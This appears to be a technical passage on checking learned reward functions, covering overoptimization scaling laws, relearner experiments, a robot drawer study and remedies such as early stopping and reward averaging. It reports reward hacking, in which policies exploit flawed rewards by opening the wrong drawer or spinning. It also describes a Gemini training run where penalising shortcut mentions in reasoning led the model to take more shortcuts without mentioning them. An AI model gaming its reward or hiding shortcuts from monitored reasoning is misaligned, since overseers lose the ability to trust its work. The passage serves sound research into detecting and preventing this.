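These discoveries don't show how a policy will behave. When Michaud and colleagues trained policies in the grid with two goals, the faulty reward worked almost as well as the true one. Reaching a goal earned about 0, but every other position earned slightly less than 0, so the agent still had a reason to reach a goal. The faulty reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would head for that object. Saliency maps give equal weight to every change in the reward, even one that leaves the best policy the same. Michaud and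 colleagues suggest building on the EPIC reward distance to identify the changes that matter. They also warn that an inspection that finds no faults can create false confidence.

Similar checks work on text. Ma and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every response in their benchmark. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, so the models weren't relying on exact wording. In another test, simple classifiers that saw only features of style, such as the frequency of common function words, picked the right response 61 to 65% of the time. These classifiers are a useful baseline, although they were trained on the benchmark's own pairs and the reward models weren't. A reward model that scores 67% on these pairs is only slightly more accurate than a method that ignores what the responses say.

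An engineer can also turn a reward into an explanation that other people can check. Michaud and colleagues describe earlier work by Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos, who fitted decision trees to a reward function and measured which features mattered most, in single cases and overall. As with a reward written in code, a reader may notice that none of the tree's branches depend on the vase. But the tree is a simplified copy of the reward function, and Michaud and colleagues point out that it may leave out faults in the original.

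### Asking people to confirm what a reward implies

A reward implies choices between outcomes, and people can accept or reject those choices without reading any code. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) looked for the shortest set of questions that would show whether an agent's values match a person's. They compared it to a driving test that any agent can take.

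Their exact test assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features which the person and the robot share, and that the robot acts optimally under its own weights w′. For every state, every best action a according to the person, and every worse action b, the test requires

w′ · (Φₐ − Φ_b) > 0,

where Φₐ and Φ_b are the total discounted features that follow each action if the robot then behaves as the person wants. This resembles Ng and Russell's condition for a reward that explains an expert's behaviour, except that the inequality is strict. A reward of zero everywhere therefore fails.

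Suppose the reward's features are cups shelved and vases broken, and the arm can go round the vase, sweep through it or stay still. The person wants it to go round. The reward ranks going round above sweeping through only if the weight on broken vases is negative, and above staying still only if the weight on shelved cups is positive. Two questions are therefore enough to test the reward, whatever its exact weights are.

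The answer holds only for that room. A robot with reward weights of 1 for a shelved cup and −0.1 for a broken vase passes there, but in a room where the only path leads through the vase, it would break the vase for a total reward of 0.9, even if the person would rather it stayed still. Brown and colleagues prove that two questions can cover every environment with the same states and reward, but only if the tester can build special environments and see the robot's complete policy in each.

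The number of questions depends on what the tester can ask:

- If the robot can report its weights, one question is enough.
- If it can report the reward of individual states, the test needs at most one state per feature.
- If it can only compare trajectories, the tester asks which of two it prefers. In one small grid world, two such comparisons were enough.
- If the tester can only watch its actions, no test is conclusive, because the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same state.

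A learned reward is easy to test in this way, because software can calculate its preference between any two trajectories. People usually can't write down their own weights, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from people's comparisons. In a driving simulator, they asked a simulated person up to 100 questions and removed the redundant ones. One of these tests classified every reward correctly with six questions. In a small pilot study using real people's answers, the test was right 72% of the time.

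The test can't detect a feature that is missing from its feature list, such as broken vases. Brown and colleagues note that robots can sometimes detect that their features don't explain a person's choices, and ask for the missing feature. This works only if the person has seen a situation in which that feature mattered.

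## Testing a learned reward by training on it

Training a policy on a learned reward tests that reward on outputs nobody chose in advance. Optimizing for high scores pushes the policy toward outputs the reward overrates, even those too rare to matter in a set of held-out pairs.

Suppose a language model gives a worthless answer one time in 100, and the reward model gives worthless answers the highest possible score but ranks all other answers correctly. About 2% of random pairs include a worthless answer, so ranking accuracy is at least 98%. With best-of-n sampling, the system returns a worthless answer whenever at least one of the n candidates is worthless, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

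To track average quality as well, suppose the other answers are spread evenly in quality between 0 and 1, and each gets a learned reward equal to its quality. A worthless answer has a quality of 0 but gets a reward of 1.

| Answers to choose from | Chance of returning a worthless one | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.918 | 0.822 |
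| 100 | 63.4% | 0.996 | 0.362 |

As the system searches more answers, the learned reward keeps rising, but the true quality peaks at about ten answers and then falls, which is called overoptimization. Ranking accuracy is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on the number of answers searched.

### How to run the test

1. Freeze the learned reward so that it can't adapt to the new policy.
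2. Train a new policy from the usual starting point, which is random parameters for many robots and an existing model for text.
3. Save the policy at regular intervals and continue well past the planned end of training. For best-of-n sampling, raise n in steps instead.
4. Score every saved policy with a measure that the reward did not supply, such as a count of broken vases or the verdicts of people who did not label the training data.
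5. Repeat with other random seeds, another type of learner and a changed environment.

Each kind of repeat can catch a different problem. If a reward misleads one training run in five, there is a 51% chance that three runs will all miss the problem, and an 11% chance that ten will. A stronger learner may exploit an error that a weaker one can't reach, like the far-sighted agent in the corridor. Changing the environment can expose a reward that works only in the original conditions, just as new tasks can expose a learned loss that works only on its training tasks.

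The measure in step 4 also has to stay out of training, or the policy will learn to satisfy it too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

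### Bad reward or failed training

If the new policy performs badly, the reward may be wrong, or training may have failed to maximise it. To help distinguish the two, the team uses the learned reward to score a few attempts known to be good, then compares those scores with the new policy's. These attempts don't have to come from an expert. A lucky success from an earlier run is enough.

| The new policy's learned reward | Its independent score | Likely explanation |
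|---|---|---|
| Higher than that of the good attempts | Low | The reward is wrong |
| Lower than that of the good attempts | Low | Training failed to find behaviour that the reward ranks higher |
| Rising | Rising | No fault has appeared yet, so training should continue |

Tien and colleagues' robot arm that learned to spin belongs in the first row, because it scored higher on the learned reward than a policy trained on the true reward did. For cases in the second row, the team can train for longer, try another algorithm or start the policy closer to success. Shang and colleagues showed that a policy can stall on mediocre outputs even when it trains on the true reward.

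If a simulator provides a trusted measure, the team can also train the same learner on that measure for the same amount of time. If this run fails too, the problem is probably the learner or the amount of training. The learned reward could still be wrong, though, because a better learner might reach states that the reward overrates.

### Rewards that can't train a new policy

Researchers often judge a learned reward by the policy that trained alongside it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call this policy the *sampler*, because its behaviour supplies the clips for comparison. They froze the finished rewards and used them to train new policies, which they call *relearners*.

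Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with simulated judges that followed the Bradley-Terry model. They kept the number of comparisons the same and varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward, for 50 relearning runs.

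Samplers that trained for longer earned higher true returns, but the relearners trained on their rewards earned lower true returns. Judging the rewards by their samplers' returns would therefore have favored the rewards that were worst for training new policies.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the choice of clips explains this. In an example with 8 million steps, nearly all the clips showed good running, while in one with 1 million steps they ranged from bad to good. A new policy starts out bad, so it needs a reward that distinguishes bad movements from slightly better ones. This is still a hypothesis, and more sampler training did not significantly worsen the problem in a small grid environment.

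Another experiment in a grid environment shows a different cause. An agent earned true reward for staying in one of two rooms. Samplers rarely visited the other room, so the reward network had little data about it and sometimes wrongly gave it a very high reward. McKinney and colleagues calculated the relearners' policies directly instead of training them, which rules out failed training as an explanation. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no true reward. With the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler.

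The samplers performed about equally well with one network or five, so their scores did not reveal the problem. When a sampler visits an overrated state, it produces new clips that the judges can use to correct the reward, but a relearner gets no such corrections. A team can accept this weakness if it only wants the original policy and will never use the reward again, as McKinney and colleagues acknowledge, but not if it plans to train a stronger learner or work in a new environment.

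### The shape of overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true performance changes as a language model trains on a learned reward. This would have required a huge number of human judgments, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. That model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them.

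They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the policy had moved from its starting point, using the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. If every output the new policy gives is twice as likely as before, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. For best-of-n sampling it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

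which gives 1.4 for n = 10 and 3.6 for n = 100.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward closely followed two formulas:

best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how strongly errors in the learned reward reduce them later. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at 0.83 when d is 1.67, which means choosing from about 43 answers. By d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, the gain has fallen to 0.63. Gao and colleagues found the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

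They also tested what makes the decline better or worse:

- Larger reward models had a smaller β, so performance peaked higher and declined more slowly.
- More comparisons generally helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models hardly improved on chance. Going through the same data four times made no difference, while four times as much data helped substantially.
- A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
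- Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain, so a safe KL limit for one method can't be used for the other.

Random errors in the reward can't explain the decline by themselves. If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, the true reward rises half as much as the learned reward and never falls. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the policy may learn to write answers far longer than anyone wants.

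Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods' results. Correcting for answer length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

The problem doesn't show up in the usual training record either. Lambert's lecture slides on RLHF describe a typical pattern in which the training reward keeps rising while performance on other evaluations peaks and then declines.

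Because the gold reward also produced the labels, Gao and colleagues' curves measure only how far the learned reward departs from its labels. They don't show where the labels differ from what people intended, as when the judges couldn't see a broken vase.

### A more accurate judge can train a worse policy

Raychev and colleagues tested their creative-writing judges this way, using the model trained on Reddit votes as the gold judge. The answer-only judges were less accurate than the reasoning judges, but policies trained against them reached a higher peak score in seven of eight matched comparisons. Their average lead across all eight was 126 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67% of the time.

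A judge can also become less useful for training a policy as its own training makes it more accurate. In one experiment, a reasoning judge agreed with the gold labels 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the 250-step judge was better.

Policies often peaked and then got worse. With a trained reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the policy's gold score rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had received no special training. Over the eight comparisons, policies lost an average of 130 points from their peak with reasoning judges and 60 with answer-only judges.

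Larger policies peaked sooner with the same reasoning judge. A policy with 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130 and one with 4 billion around step 320, while smaller ones were still near their best at the end of training. Gao and colleagues found almost no effect of policy size, but they measured distance from the starting policy rather than the number of steps, so the results don't necessarily conflict. A stopping point that works for a small policy may be too late for a large one.

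These results depend on the gold judge, an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family. It may simply have shared the answer-only judges' preferences, and no person judged the stories. When another model compared the best outputs from two of the settings, it picked the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which could easily be chance.

The gold score also didn't capture obvious repetition across stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy opened with the same line. A judge that sees two stories at a time can't detect an opening repeated across thousands of them, so an independent measure should also evaluate the outputs as a group.

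### Robots that learn to use the wrong object

A policy can become more successful and more harmful at the same time. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers, using the visual reward models Robometer and RoboReward. The simulator recorded when the robot opened the middle drawer and when it wrongly opened the upper one. As a control, they trained the robot on the simulator's measure of task completion.

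| Training reward | Success | Opened the wrong drawer and failed |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Simulator's completion measure | 31.1% | 15.7% |

A team that tracked only the success rate would have seen steady improvement with both reward models. Robometer's overall accuracy was also misleading. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The overall figure was higher because most failed attempts had made little progress and were easy to recognise.

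The robot learned this behaviour even though Robometer scored successes slightly higher on average (0.64) than wrong-drawer failures (0.61). Both scores were well above the average over all attempts, 0.32. If training penalises moving away from the initial policy with weight β, the optimal policy multiplies the initial probability of each attempt by a number proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward. Attempts that score well above average, including wrong-drawer failures, therefore become more common.

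A rough calculation uses the average score for each kind of attempt, which works out to 0.18 for the remaining failures. With β = 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while the remaining failures would fall from 69% to 47%. The observed changes were similar.

This reasoning leads to a check that a team can run before training:

1. Run the initial policy several hundred times.
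2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, using a simulator or by watching videos.
3. Score all the attempts with the learned reward.
4. Reject or repair the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

For the drawers, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt, so its score is compared with the overall average. In another task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a second cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacks of the wrong cube mainly replaced correct stacks, and Luo and colleagues compared the scores of these two outcomes. In one arrangement, wrong stacks scored 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so the researchers predicted that training would make wrong stacks more common, and their share rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, the researchers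 predicted no increase, and wrong stacks disappeared.

The check was right in all nine main studies, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But the studies cover only two tasks, and the check works only for a failure that someone has thought to label. In the vase example, the team would have to label attempts in which the arm shelves the cup but breaks the vase.

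Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its initial position and produces new images, which Robometer scores. Because a wrongly opened drawer is back in its initial position in these images, the average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27. Training on this reward gave a success rate of 31.3% with 16.0% wrong-drawer failures, almost the same as training on the completion measure.

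The policies behaved similarly on a real robot, with 120 trials for each kind of training. The wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% for the initial policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer, 10.0% after training on the completion measure and 10.8% with the repaired reward.

But the repair would make the vase problem worse. If the instruction didn't mention the vase, the simulator would restore it before Robometer received the images, so breaking it wouldn't lower the robot's reward. Luo and colleagues also tried giving no reward whenever an unmentioned object moved. This failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

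### Remedies during training

The simplest remedy is to stop early and keep the saved policy with the best independent score. In Raychev and colleagues' example, this would have kept the policy that scored 803 instead of the one that scored 501. The best of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the policy is, so the team should test the chosen policy again on new data.

How far training can safely go depends on how many comparisons the reward learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the greatest possible gain is roughly

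σ√(2 · min(K, ln(pM))),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and σ the spread in true quality between outputs. The constant p is the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds ln(pM), further optimisation can't raise this limit and risks overoptimization.

If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln(pM) from 6.4 to 12.6. Using 500 times as much data therefore roughly doubles how far the policy should move, but raises the possible gain by only about 40%. In experiments with reward models of three sizes, the best gain closely followed the square root of ln M. These experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing outputs, with labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human judges or by training policies.

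Early stopping doesn't help if the harm begins at once. In one set of Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments, successes and wrong-drawer failures both increased from the first saved policy onwards, so no stopping point gave more successes without more of these failures.

A penalty for moving away from the starting policy has a similar effect to early stopping. Gao and colleagues varied this penalty and found that it raised the learned reward at a given KL divergence from the starting policy but did not measurably change the gold reward. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. In the drawer experiments, optimising more gently slowed the growth in wrong-drawer failures but did not stop it.

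Too strong a penalty can also prevent useful learning. Raychev and colleagues weakened theirs from 0.1 to 0.002, and the policy's peak gold score rose from 357 to 1,122. A team therefore needs an independent measure to choose both the penalty and when to stop training.

Averaging several reward models, by contrast, changes the reward itself. Suppose five networks each give good behaviour a reward of 5, but one mistakenly gives an unfamiliar state 10 while the others give it 0. A policy trained on the mistaken network alone would seek out that state. A policy trained on the average would prefer the good behaviour, because the state's average reward is only 2. This is how averaging five networks helped McKinney and colleagues' relearners. The benefit may be smaller in larger systems, and Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work which found that combining reward models reduces the exploitation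 of errors without eliminating it. Averaging also can't correct an error that all the networks share, such as failing to account for the vase because it was hidden in all the clips they learned from.

New judgments during training can correct the reward where the current policy exploits it. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a team divides training into k equal stretches and collects new comparisons for each, the final gold reward should rise by

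β · d · ln k.

With β = 0.1 and d = 5, four stretches would add 0.69. They did not test this prediction. It assumes that α and β are the same in every stretch, and it must fail when the stretches become very short.

McKinney and colleagues' results suggest also keeping clips of early, clumsy behaviour in the data, because a reward learned mainly from a skilled policy's behaviour may be unable to train a new policy. New comparisons may still fail to correct a reward that depends on the wrong feature, as in Tien and colleagues' experiments, or that leaves out something the judges can't see.
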